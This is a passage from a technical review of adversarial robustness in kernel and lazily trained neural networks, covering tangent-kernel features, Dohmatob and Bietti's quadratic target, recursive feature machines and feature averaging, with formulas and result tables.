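Throughout training, the network's loss gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the kernel's. For MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe plot the cosine between the two gradients on a scale from 0.7 to 1. Two random directions in MNIST's 784-dimensional input space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. If the entries of the two gradients behave like correlated Gaussian variables, a cosine of 0.7 means that, under a linear approximation, a one-step attack computed from the kernel raises the network's loss 70% as much as one computed from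 the network itself.

Robust accuracy fell by about as much under perturbations computed from the kernel as under those computed from the network, eventually to 0%. The CIFAR-10 result, at a budget of 8/255, is better evidence than the MNIST result. On MNIST the budget was 0.3, which allows a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.4, almost as long as a typical digit image. Both attacks left less than about 2% accuracy from epoch 100 onwards, so accuracy could hardly differ between them.

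These tests also show that the part of the function that a lazily trained network learns can be fragile, which fills a gap in the theory of lazy training. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the fragility comes from the random function that the network computes before training. The kernel formula contains no such function, and Tsilivis and Kempe removed it from the networks, but a one-step attack still succeeded.

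Networks with different random initializations had almost the same loss gradients, all close to the kernel's. This helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks with the same architecture, since those networks approximate the same kernel machine. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), a survey, describes the perturbations as transferring strongly between models and performing almost as well as PGD. However, the plotted MNIST comparison is only with the one-step attack, and every network in these tests was wide, shallow and trained in the lazy regime.

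The prediction fails for a network that leaves the lazy regime. In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022) made adversarial examples from the tangent kernel of an untrained ResNet-18. These examples did not transfer at all to the same network after full training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The researchers conclude that theories based on the initial kernel may not describe the adversarial examples of practical networks.

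### Splitting the predictor into features

Let $v_i$ be the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and $\lambda_i$ their eigenvalues. A network trained to the end, so that it fits every label, predicts with the sum of $n$ functions

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \frac{v_i^\top Y}{\lambda_i}\,K(x,X)\,v_i.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe call each of these functions a feature. On the training inputs, feature $i$ equals the component of the labels along $v_i$. The predictor is the sum of the features, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients, and one can see how much each feature contributes to an attack.

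A feature's usefulness is its accuracy on held-out images when used alone to classify them, and its robustness is that accuracy after an attack on the feature itself. A feature is useful if it beats guessing, which is 50% accurate for cars against planes and 10% for the ten digits. A useful feature is non-robust if the attack reduces its accuracy to about zero.

A linear kernel with two input coordinates is enough to produce both kinds. Suppose that $x_1$ equals the label $y$ for 80% of examples and $-y$ for the rest, while $x_2$ is always $0.01y$. The predictor that fits every label with the smallest norm is $100x_2$, and it splits into two features:

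| Function | Formula, approximately | Eigenvalue divided by $n$ | Accuracy | Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | $0.6x_1$ | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| Feature 2 | $100x_2 - 0.6x_1$ | 0.000064 | 100% | 0% |
| Whole predictor | $100x_2$ | – | 100% | 0% |

The model learns feature 1 about 16,000 times faster than feature 2. If training stops after it has learned feature 1 but before it learns feature 2, the model is 80% accurate with or without the attack. Further training makes it perfect on clean inputs but useless under attack, even though the kernel stays the same throughout.

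### Robust features have large eigenvalues

Tsilivis and Kempe calculated the first 100 features for seven tangent kernels, five of fully connected networks and two of convolutional ones. On both datasets, the robust features were mostly those with the largest eigenvalues, which a wide network learns first. Many later features were useful but lost their accuracy under attack.

They plotted each feature's gradient at an image to see what the feature responds to. For a photograph of a car, the first five features looked similar across all seven kernels. The fourth seemed to represent the dominant colour and the fifth horizontal edges. The useful non-robust features looked like random noise.

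The RKHS norm helps to explain this order. The norm of feature $i$ is $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, and its typical score on the training inputs is $|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt n$. To change the feature's sign at an input with a typical score, an attacker must therefore move the input's feature vector (its image under $\Phi$) by at least

$$\frac{|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt n}{|v_i^\top Y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_i}{n}}.$$

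If one eigenvalue is a hundredth of another, this guarantee is ten times weaker. The guarantee is only a lower bound, so it doesn't prove that features with small eigenvalues are fragile, but the attacks show that many of them are.

For a linear kernel, the eigenvalues measure how much the inputs vary in each direction, and real photographs contain informative directions with very little variation. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the last 1,024 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 principal components hold only 0.02% of the variance. These components are still useful for ordinary classification, but robust classifiers failed on them even for the training images. An attacker could typically erase them from an image by moving the image 1.4% of its distance from the average image.

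But a feature with a large eigenvalue isn't necessarily meaningful. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the same definition of a feature to study shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. In one of its training sets, 95% of the digits from 0 to 4 have a small patch in the corner, but only 5% of the digits from 5 to 9 do. In a small convolutional network, the features with large eigenvalues responded mainly to the patch. In photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, they responded mainly to the background. A faint perturbation probably couldn't hide a visible patch, so such a feature could be robust and still fail on new data where the patch no longer predicts the label.

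### Keeping only the robust features

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether leaving out the non-robust features would make a classifier robust. They ranked the features by robustness and built classifiers from up to 30 of the most robust, without changing their eigenvalues. For classifying cars against planes, this gave some robustness, which was highest at an intermediate number of features. On the ten MNIST digits, they could not get worthwhile accuracy without losing robustness. They conclude that the robust features of an ordinary model are unlikely to be enough, and that some form of adversarial training seems necessary.

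Part of the problem is that Tsilivis and Kempe call a feature robust if its accuracy on attacked images is clearly above zero. A two-class feature that is right on 20% of attacked images qualifies, though this is worse than random guessing. A feature that gives every image the same sign also qualifies, because it is right half the time whatever the attacker does. There is no particular reason to expect a sum of such features to be a robust classifier.

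The experiment also kept each chosen feature at its original weight in the prediction. Fu and Wang's Adv-NTK made fixed kernels much more robust by tuning the coefficients instead. So the MNIST result shows that selecting features this way is not enough to make a classifier robust, but it doesn't show that a fixed kernel cannot support a robust one.

The evidence that useful non-robust features exist in fixed kernels is stronger. With two classes, the architecture and training images alone determine a feature's shape, and the labels set only its sign and size, through the single number $v_i^\top Y$. A network therefore need not learn to represent a pattern for it to predict the label and still be reversible by an imperceptible change. One-step attacks are enough to support this conclusion, but not to establish that a feature is robust.

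### How training changes the kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe also followed how the tangent kernel of a six-layer convolutional network changed on CIFAR-10, under ordinary training and under training against PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. They measured how far the kernel matrix had rotated between two epochs $s$ and $t$ by

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathbf K_s \mathbf K_t)}{\|\mathbf K_s\|\,\|\mathbf K_t\|},$$

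which is 0 if the two matrices differ only in scale. They also tracked the size of the matrix and the share of its squared eigenvalues that belongs to the largest 20:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Fast at first, then slower | Larger in total, but almost stops after a few epochs |
| Norm | Keeps growing and ends orders of magnitude larger | Stops growing early |
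| Share of the top 20 eigenvalues | Lower | Higher, and stays high |

Tsilivis and Kempe infer that an adversarially trained network learns new robust features and relies on them more. But they measured the robustness of features only in fixed kernels, so they assume that the top features of the changed kernel are also robust. The difference in norm is hard to interpret too, since merely scaling up a network's output also enlarges its kernel.

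Larger learning rates in ordinary training also shift the kernel's alignment with the target towards the leading eigenvectors, according to *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025). This effect cannot explain the contrast in the table, because Tsilivis and Kempe used the same learning rate for both kinds of training.

Loo and colleagues studied ResNet-18 and agree that the kernel settles early, within about 30 of 100 epochs, and that adversarial training leads to a different kernel. They seem to disagree about the spectrum, since they found that the adversarial kernel has a higher effective rank, meaning its eigenvalues are more evenly spread.

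Both results can be true, because one measure squares the eigenvalues, which gives the small ones much less weight. In a matrix with 20 eigenvalues of 10 and 230 eigenvalues of 1, the top 20 account for 90% of the sum of squared eigenvalues, and the effective rank is 147. In a matrix with 30 eigenvalues of 10 and the rest zero, the top 20 account for only 67%, and the effective rank is 30. The first matrix is therefore more concentrated by the squared measure but more spread out by effective rank. The two teams also used different networks.

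In *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023), Li, Li and colleagues object that both 2022 papers cover only the early part of training. This is not quite fair to Tsilivis and Kempe, who trained for 200 epochs, though they skipped the standard adversarial training step of lowering the learning rate. Li and colleagues lowered it at epochs 100 and 150. Between epochs 10 and 100, the kernel of their ResNet-18 hardly changed under ordinary training or any of three kinds of adversarial training.

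Li and colleagues also studied catastrophic overfitting, in which training against one-step attacks suddenly stops protecting against stronger ones. They trace it to a kernel whose features have become too equal in importance. Tsilivis and Kempe had seen a hint of this on MNIST, where training against the one-step attack reduced the top eigenvalues' share below its level in ordinary training.

### Robustness from a frozen kernel

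Loo and colleagues tested more directly whether a learned kernel is robust. They trained ResNet-18 for some number of epochs, then replaced it with its linear approximation around the current weights and subtracted the network's current output. The resulting model starts out predicting zero everywhere and keeps the learned kernel fixed. They trained this model for another 100 epochs. Any robustness it gains when trained without adversarial examples must come from the kernel.

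These are CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. For comparison, ordinary adversarial training without freezing gave 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy.

| Frozen kernel | Clean training: clean | Clean training: attacked | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.1 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
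| After ordinary training | 85.1 | 41.4 | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 | 55.5 | 81.2 | 57.5 |

The 41.4% is the most surprising figure, because the ordinary network that supplied this kernel had no robust accuracy. Loo and colleagues suggest that the kernel becomes robust only late in training, after the network has fitted most of the data using earlier, non-robust kernels. Their transfer tests fit this explanation, since adversarial examples made early in ordinary training, around epoch 15, fooled the finished network better than examples from somewhat later epochs.

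They have no clear explanation for the 76.2%, which is far above what adversarial training achieved on the whole network, and they warn that PGD was not designed for linearised networks. Gradient masking is a particular concern because the linearised model's score is discontinuous in the input. A ReLU network's output is continuous, but its gradient with respect to the weights, from which the linearised model is built, jumps whenever the input switches a hidden unit on or off. The input gradient contains no information about these jumps, so it could mislead PGD, as it did on Yadav and colleagues' Laplacian random features. The jumps average out in an infinitely wide network, but ResNet-18 has a finite width.

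Another result is consistent with masking. With a kernel learned in ten epochs of adversarial training, the frozen model had 62.1% accuracy under attack. When Loo and colleagues instead let the weights train normally with a tiny learning rate, the kernel rotated by only 0.014 on their measure, but accuracy under attack fell to 45.0%. They take this to mean that robustness depends on keeping the kernel frozen. The drop could also occur because PGD works better on a network that hasn't been linearised.

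PGD reduced the accuracy of the model with the untrained kernel to 0.0%, so the jumps don't always make PGD fail. An attack that compares scores at separate points, such as SPSA with many draws, could show whether the learned kernels are as robust as they look, but it would not change the 0.0% for the untrained kernel.

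## One target learned with fixed and with learned features

Tests on real images leave open whether the frozen kernels that Loo and colleagues took from trained networks are robust or only hard for PGD to attack. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) study a problem simple enough to analyze with formulas instead of attacks. They train two-layer networks on one target in four ways, only one of which learns features, and calculate how sensitive each trained model is.

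### A quadratic target and four ways to fit it

The inputs have $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and the target is

$$f^*(x) = x^\top B x - \mathrm{tr}\,B,$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace makes the average value zero. The problem comes from Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, who calculated test errors but not robustness. The training data are unlimited, so label noise has no effect, unlike in the finite-sample trade-offs for random features. The number of hidden units $m$ grows in proportion to $d$.

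- Full training changes the hidden weights by stochastic gradient descent and so learns features.
- The random features model trains only the output weights.
- The neural tangent model is the network's linear approximation around its random start, without the function that the network computes before training.
- Lazy training uses the same approximation but keeps that initial function.

With the activation $u^2$, each of these models is a quadratic function with some matrix $M$ in place of $B$. The methods differ in how close $M$ can get to $B$.

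Full training finds the best approximation that $m$ hidden units allow, which keeps the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $B$ and drops the rest. The neural tangent model misses only the part of $B$ that acts entirely within directions perpendicular to all the random weight vectors. Once $m$ reaches $d$, no such directions remain and the model fits the target perfectly.

Random features do worse because $B$ has 101,475 free entries at $d = 450$, far too many for a few thousand output weights to fit separately. If the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and $m$ is many times $d$ but still far below $d^2$, the best $M$ is the identity matrix times the average eigenvalue of $B$.

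### Mean squared gradient as a measure of robustness

Dohmatob and Bietti measure sensitivity by the mean squared length of the input gradient, relative to the target's own:

$$s = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f^*(x)\|^2}.$$

A constant function has $s = 0$ and the target has $s = 1$. The normalised test error $e$ is the mean squared error divided by the error of a model that always outputs zero.

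An attacker with a small $\ell_2$ budget $\varepsilon$ can cause a mean squared change in the score of about $\varepsilon^2$ times the mean squared gradient. This change accounts for almost all of the model's squared error under attack if the model already fits the target closely, but not if the fit is poor, because the attacker can then add to an existing error.

Dohmatob's earlier work on memorisation used the same average in place of a Lipschitz constant. The two can differ widely on quadratic functions. If the function varies along only one direction, the steepest gradient at inputs of typical length is $\sqrt d$ times the root mean square gradient, or about 21 times at $d = 450$.

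### Why error and sensitivity sum to one

Write $\|M\|^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of $M$. A quadratic model's score has variance $2\|M\|^2$, and its mean squared gradient is $4\|M\|^2$, so

$$e = \frac{\|B-M\|^2}{\|B\|^2}, \qquad s = \frac{\|M\|^2}{\|B\|^2}.$$

The neural tangent and random features models choose $M$ by least squares from a linear space, which leaves a remainder $B - M$ perpendicular to $M$. Under full training the remainder is also perpendicular, since it consists of the eigenvectors that the network dropped. Pythagoras' theorem then gives $\|M\|^2 + \|B-M\|^2 = \|B\|^2$, and therefore

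$$e + s = 1.$$

Dohmatob and Bietti prove this for full training at every width, for random features in the limit of very large $m/d$, and for the neural tangent model when all eigenvalues of $B$ are equal. The argument from Pythagoras extends the neural tangent result to any $B$. Their printed formula gives a lower sensitivity when the eigenvalues differ, because it uses only half of one part of the optimal fit. The argument from Pythagoras also covers random features of any width with the activation $u^2$. Other activations add non-quadratic parts, whose mean squared gradient is not twice their variance, so with those activations the sum is exactly one only in the wide limit.

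For example, let $B$ have the eigenvalues 4, 1, 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 18. They stand for the eigenvalues of a large matrix in which each occurs equally often, so one hidden unit here represents $d/4$ units in the large network. For the neural tangent model with $\rho = m/d$ below 1, Ghorbani and colleagues' formula gives an average error of $(1-\rho)^2 + \rho(1-\rho)\beta$, where $\beta = (\mathrm{tr}\,B)^2/(d\|B\|^2)$ is 0.5 in this example.

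| Model | Hidden units | Error $e$ | Sensitivity $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Full training | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Neural tangent | 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Neural tangent | 3 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Neural tangent | 4 or more | 0 | 1 |
| Random features, no favoured direction | Very many | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With one hidden unit, full training learns the eigenvalue 4, whose square accounts for 16 of the 18. The random features model sets all four eigenvalues to their average of 1.5, which accounts for $4 \times 1.5^2 = 9$, half of the 18.

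Learning the target better therefore raises a model's sensitivity, but only up to the sensitivity of the target. Feature learning raises sensitivity only by letting a small network fit more of the target, so a fixed-feature model that reaches the same error has the same sensitivity. Random features can fit this target perfectly, with $s = 1$, if the distribution of their weights matches $B$ and the model is wide enough.

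Dohmatob and Bietti checked the formulas in simulations with $d = 450$. For random features, they compared weights that favour no direction with weights that match $B$. Error and sensitivity followed the predicted curves. For networks with trained hidden weights, they used a million examples to approximate unlimited data, varied the width from 10 to 1,500 and made all the eigenvalues of $B$ equal. The neural tangent results also matched the theory.

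### A less sensitive model can do worse under attack

Dohmatob and Bietti describe the relation as a trade-off between approximation and robustness. This could suggest that a poorer fit at least offers some protection. But in high dimensions the squared error under attack can be estimated as Hassani and Javanmard did for random features, by treating the model's error as Gaussian and its gradient length as constant. Divided by the target's variance, it comes to about

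$$e + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\varepsilon\sqrt{2es} + 2\varepsilon^2 s.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, about 1% of the length of a typical input with 450 coordinates, a perfect fit scores 0.08. The fully trained network with one hidden unit scores 0.32 and the wide random features model 0.77, even though both are less sensitive than the perfect fit. When $s = 1 - e$, the expression is a concave function of $e$, so it is always lowest either when the model fits the target perfectly or when it outputs zero everywhere. Outputting zero is better only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.71.

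If the sign of the score decides a class, $s$ is even less informative because, like the other gradient measures, it doesn't account for the size of the score. For any of these quadratic models, including the target and an untrained network, the typical score is $\sqrt2\,\|M\|$ and the typical gradient length is $2\|M\|$. By a linear approximation, the typical distance to a sign change is therefore about 0.71, or 3% of the input's length at $d = 450$. Robust accuracy would depend on which signs are right and how the scores are spread, which $s$ doesn't measure.

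Zhu and colleagues prefer a similar average measure over classification error under attack because it can exclude the influence of how well a network learns. On this quadratic target, the average does not exclude that influence, since $s$ is one minus the test error.

None of the four methods trains against an attacker. In *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2024) study which features such training needs when the target depends on only a few directions of the input, such as the three with nonzero eigenvalues in the example above. They prove that, for squared error and $\ell_2$ attacks, some optimal predictor uses only these directions, provided that the input's components along them are independent of the rest of the input.

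The proof takes any predictor and averages it over the irrelevant directions. The averaged predictor can't do worse under attack, because the attacker could already perturb only the relevant directions, and averaging never increases the expected worst squared error against such perturbations. At least for targets of this kind, one can therefore learn the directions by ordinary training and then train only the output layer against attacks. The number of extra examples needed for this second step doesn't grow with $d$.

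### What happens to the random initial function

With the activation $u^2$ and random output weights of variance $1/m$, the matrix of the initial function has a squared norm of about 1. The initial function's sensitivity relative to the target is therefore about $s_0 = 1/\|B\|^2$.

Dohmatob and Bietti simulated two cases, which they call small and large initialisation. In the small case, $\|B\|^2 = 1$, so the initial function is already about as sensitive as the target. For the large case, they left the network unchanged and scaled the target down to $\|B\|^2 = 1/d$, which makes the initial function about 450 times as sensitive as the target.

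They state that the initial function doesn't affect the test error after training but adds its full sensitivity $s_0$ to that of the neural tangent model, and they report that the simulations agree. This can't be true of the whole trained network, because the test error is zero once $m$ reaches $d$, so the network equals the target and its sensitivity must be 1.

The error is in the proof, which calculates the gradient of the learned correction and leaves out the initial function. The correction has to cancel the initial function to reach the target, so the correction alone has a sensitivity of $1 + s_0$. The simulated curves probably leave out the initial function too.

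The initial function does matter if training stops before removing it. In a lazily trained network much wider than $d$, gradient descent shrinks the gap between $M$ and $B$ at nearly the same rate in every direction. When a fraction $q$ of the gap remains, the average error and sensitivity are about

$$e = q^2(1+s_0), \qquad s = (1-q)^2 + q^2 s_0.$$

| Gap remaining | $e$, starting from zero | $s$, starting from zero | $e$, with $s_0 = 450$ | $s$, with $s_0 = 450$ |
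|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 451 | 450 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 4.5 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.045 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A large random initial function thus adds sensitivity without improving the fit, and it adds the same amount, $q^2s_0$, to the error. In Dohmatob and Bietti's own analysis of random features, which uses a ridge penalty to represent early stopping, the initial function also increases both error and sensitivity. Without the penalty, the initial function disappears completely.

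Low test error rules out high sensitivity in this problem. By the triangle inequality, $s$ is at most $(1+\sqrt e)^2$ for any quadratic model, so an error of 1% limits the sensitivity to 1.21 times the target's. The bound requires test inputs that vary in every direction.

### Directions in which the data never vary

If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the loss doesn't depend on the components of the first-layer weights perpendicular to it. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that these components therefore keep their random initial values however long training lasts. The one-step attacks on lazily trained networks also rely on a random function that remains after training, but this result doesn't require lazy training, so the network may learn features inside the subspace and still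 keep its random weights outside it.

Suppose that $\ell$ of the $d$ directions are missing from the data, $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are active at an input in the subspace, and the initial weights have variance $1/d$. With high probability, the part of the gradient that points out of the subspace has a length between

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

For 784-pixel images confined to 32 dimensions, with half the units active, this value is between 0.49 and 0.98. Dividing the initial weights by 10 divides both limits by 10. Weight decay has a similar effect because it shrinks the weights that fitting the data does not change.

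Melamed and colleagues also construct a single direction that, when added or subtracted, can change the class of any input in the subspace that has enough active units of the right sign. The proof requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$. In the image example, this limits the network to three hidden units.

In experiments, they trained more realistic, three-layer networks on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions and on random points from a 28-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. They then attacked 200 points from each dataset with PGD. With smaller initial weights in the first layer, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace needed larger perturbations. The change made almost no difference to attacks within the subspace, where training had determined the function.

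Ordinary MNIST images fit this description only approximately. Melamed and colleagues find that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance. The images still vary slightly in many other directions, so training can change some of the weights in those directions.

A kernel machine does not start from a random function, so none remains after training. For the Gaussian, Laplacian and infinitely wide ReLU kernels, the gradient of $K(x, x_i)$ with respect to $x$ is a combination of $x$ and $x_i$. If both lie in the subspace, so does the gradient, and a small step out of the subspace leaves the score unchanged to first order. An infinitely wide, lazily trained network that starts at zero has the same property, so at such inputs its score can change to first order only along directions within the subspace.

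## Models that learn features: what changes when the kernel adapts

To find out how feature learning increases or reduces adversarial vulnerability, we need to study models whose kernel changes during training. It also helps to distinguish three claims that "feature learning causes vulnerability" can refer to.

### Necessary, sufficient or only an influence

Several accurate models with fixed kernels are easy to fool, so vulnerability does not require feature learning. For instance, Tsilivis and Kempe's wide, lazily trained networks eventually lost all their accuracy on photographs of cars and planes at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

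Some ways of learning features may make a model fragile on data for which a robust model exists. This is more plausible than the claim that feature learning is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, which a single robust model that learns features would refute.

Feature learning could also change how large a perturbation the attacker needs, or which perturbations work, without being necessary or sufficient. To test this, one compares models that differ only in whether the kernel adapts. Four things have to stay the same:

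- Clean accuracy, because a model that fits less of the target can look less sensitive, as on Dohmatob and Bietti's quadratic target.
- The data, including how detailed the labels are.
- The size of the random function that the model computes before training, which can make a network fragile whatever it learns afterwards.
- The strength of the attack. Running PGD with the same settings on two models isn't enough if the gradients vanish in one of them.

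Few comparisons meet all four conditions.

### Recursive feature machines

The smallest step away from a fixed kernel is to let training reweight the input directions. Recursive feature machines (RFMs), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced, do this with a matrix $M$ inside an ordinary kernel:

$$K_M(x,z) = K(\sqrt{M}\,x, \sqrt{M}\,z).$$

Training starts with $M = I$, which gives the ordinary kernel machine. After fitting it, one computes the average gradient outer product over the training inputs,

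$$M_{t+1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f_t(x_i)\,\nabla f_t(x_i)^\top,$$

and fits a new kernel machine with this matrix. With several classes, one adds up the outer products for all the class scores. Each repetition is one round of feature learning.

Suppose that the inputs have two coordinates, and that the first fit has gradient $(1, 0.2)$ at half of the training inputs and $(1, -0.2)$ at the other half. The off-diagonal terms cancel, leaving

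$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A Gaussian kernel now uses the squared distance $(x_1 - z_1)^2 + 0.04\,(x_2-z_2)^2$, so its length scale is five times as long along the second coordinate as along the first. If the second coordinate is unrelated to the label, this should make the model more robust, because an attacker gains less by changing that coordinate.

But the same update can remove a robust feature. In the earlier example with a linear kernel, $x_1$ equals the label $y$ for 80% of inputs and $x_2$ is always $0.01y$. The predictor that fits every label is $100x_2$, with gradient $(0, 100)$ everywhere. The update therefore gives the new kernel

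$$K_M(x,z) = 10{,}000\,x_2z_2,$$

which is $+1$ for every pair of inputs with the same label and $-1$ for every other pair. This kernel fits the task perfectly, so it counts as feature learning even in the strict sense. With the original kernel, stopping early left a model that relied on $x_1$ and kept 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.03. With the new kernel, stopping early can't help, because $x_1$ has disappeared and every score depends on $x_2$ alone.

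If an attacker adds the same small perturbation $\delta$ to every training input, the mean squared change in the score is about $\delta^\top M_{t+1}\,\delta$. The update therefore stretches the input space most in the direction to which the previous model was most sensitive. The next fit can compensate by changing its coefficients, so robustness doesn't have to fall with every round, but the method does nothing to keep it from falling.

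The update also changes the kernel's overall length scale. Tripling all the gradients multiplies $M$ by nine and divides the length scale by three, unless one rescales $M$ afterwards. An RFM can therefore differ from its base kernel in length scale as well as in the directions it has learned.

### Robustness after reweighting

In a 2026 comparison, Yadav and colleagues trained RFMs with the square loss for up to five rounds. The RFMs were about as robust as kernel ridge regression on FashionMNIST, but clearly less robust on KMNIST and QMNIST at all budgets, under both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Ridge regression was often more robust when the RFM had gained clean accuracy. With the Laplacian kernel, robust accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased.

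On SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, the Gaussian RFM was the most robust of the models in the main comparison. Yadav and colleagues explain this by the robustness of its base kernel, but the RFM beats that kernel only at small budgets:

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Base kernel | RFM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 1/255 | 58.2 | 71.1 |
| 2/255 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| 4/255 | 46.0 | 36.1 |
| 8/255 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
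| 20/255 | 21.3 | 9.8 |

Feature learning raised clean accuracy by 20 percentage points, but this advantage disappears at a perturbation size between 2/255 and 4/255. At 8/255, the RFM keeps 26% of its clean accuracy, compared with 55% for the base kernel.

Part of the difference could come from the attack. The base kernel is the Gaussian machine with a length scale of 0.05, at which gradients can easily vanish. If the matrix $M$ lengthens the scale in some directions, PGD may work better on the RFM. The crossover would then partly reflect a more effective attack rather than a more fragile model.

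On tabular data, feature learning had effects in both directions. These are accuracies in per cent at the smallest budget, counting only the altered records that satisfied the datasets' constraints:

| Dataset | Ridge, clean | RFM, clean | Ridge, attacked | RFM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 89.7 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 75.0 |
| Adult | 72.4 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| Phishing | 92.6 | 95.2 | 31.1 | 63.5 |

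On Bank Marketing, the fairest comparison because the clean accuracies are equal, the RFM loses about 11 points more under attack than ridge regression. On Phishing, however, it keeps twice as much accuracy under attack as ridge regression. Reweighting directions evidently affects vulnerability, but whether it helps depends on the dataset.

### How gradient descent merges features

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in one setting, a network learns fragile features although robust ones exist. The data form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. The cluster centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are perpendicular to each other and have length $\sqrt d$. Each input is a centre plus Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Roughly half the clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class.

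A robust network exists for these data. It has one hidden unit per cluster, with a bias that keeps the unit inactive elsewhere, and it withstands perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. No classifier can do much better, since two centres are only $\sqrt{2d}$ apart.

Gradient descent doesn't find this network. Li and colleagues train the hidden layer of a two-layer ReLU network with the logistic loss from very small starting weights. They prove that the result is close to a multiple of

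$$f(x) = \max\Bigl(0, \sum_{j \in J_+} \langle \mu_j, x\rangle\Bigr) - \max\Bigl(0, \sum_{j \in J_-} \langle \mu_j, x\rangle\Bigr),$$

where $J_+$ and $J_-$ are the sets of positive and negative clusters. All the hidden units for a class point in the direction of that class's average centre.

Roughly, this happens because the network's output is nearly zero at the start, so every training example contributes about equally to the weight updates. A hidden unit with a positive output weight moves towards all the positive centres and away from the negative ones. It soon responds to every positive cluster, and further training strengthens the same combination. If one cluster has a lower score than the others, its examples contribute larger updates, which evens out the weights. The class labels do not push the unit to specialise in one cluster.

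The network classifies clean inputs almost perfectly, but an attacker can exploit the sum. At the centre of a positive cluster the score is $d$. The attacker subtracts a little of every positive centre and adds a little of every negative one. A total step of length $r$ in this direction lowers the score by $r\sqrt{kd}$, so the attacker reaches the boundary at

$$r = \sqrt{d/k}.$$

Li and colleagues prove that robust accuracy is close to zero once the attacker's budget is a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{d/k}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $k$ is the number of clusters. For 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is 17.5, whereas the midpoint between two centres is 39.2 from each. For 100 clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is only 5.5.

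Their proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, which is ten billion dimensions for ten clusters if the constant is 1. But the averaged weights also appeared in their simulation with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, so the averaging doesn't seem to require so many dimensions.

Fixed kernels trained on the cluster centres give a useful comparison. With a linear kernel, the minimum-norm fit is $\sum_j y_j\langle\mu_j, x\rangle/d$, which has the same boundary distance of $\sqrt{d/k}$. Feature learning has therefore made the network no more fragile than the simplest fixed-kernel machine. With a polynomial kernel of degree 2 and no constant, the fit is

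$$f(x) = \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{j=1}^k y_j\,\langle \mu_j, x\rangle^2.$$

To reach the kernel classifier's boundary from a positive centre, the attacker must make the squared overlaps with the negative centres add up to the squared overlap with the positive one. Spreading the perturbation over many clusters no longer helps, and the shortest successful perturbation has length $0.71\sqrt d$ for any number of clusters. So a fixed kernel can be much more robust here than a network that learns features, but only if it is the right kernel.

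### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues then train on the same inputs but label each one with its cluster instead of only its class. The network outputs a separate score for each cluster, and the two-class prediction is the total probability of the positive clusters minus that of the negative ones. They prove that gradient descent now aligns each hidden unit with a single cluster centre, and that the two-class prediction withstands perturbations of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible order.

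This network learns features and is robust, so feature learning isn't sufficient for vulnerability. Fitting the cluster labels doesn't guarantee robustness either. Li and colleagues construct another network that fits them almost perfectly but adds to each cluster's direction the sum of all the centres in its class, which makes the network vulnerable to perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. Gradient descent from small weights avoids this solution. The same training method therefore produces fragile features with coarse labels and robust features with cluster labels.

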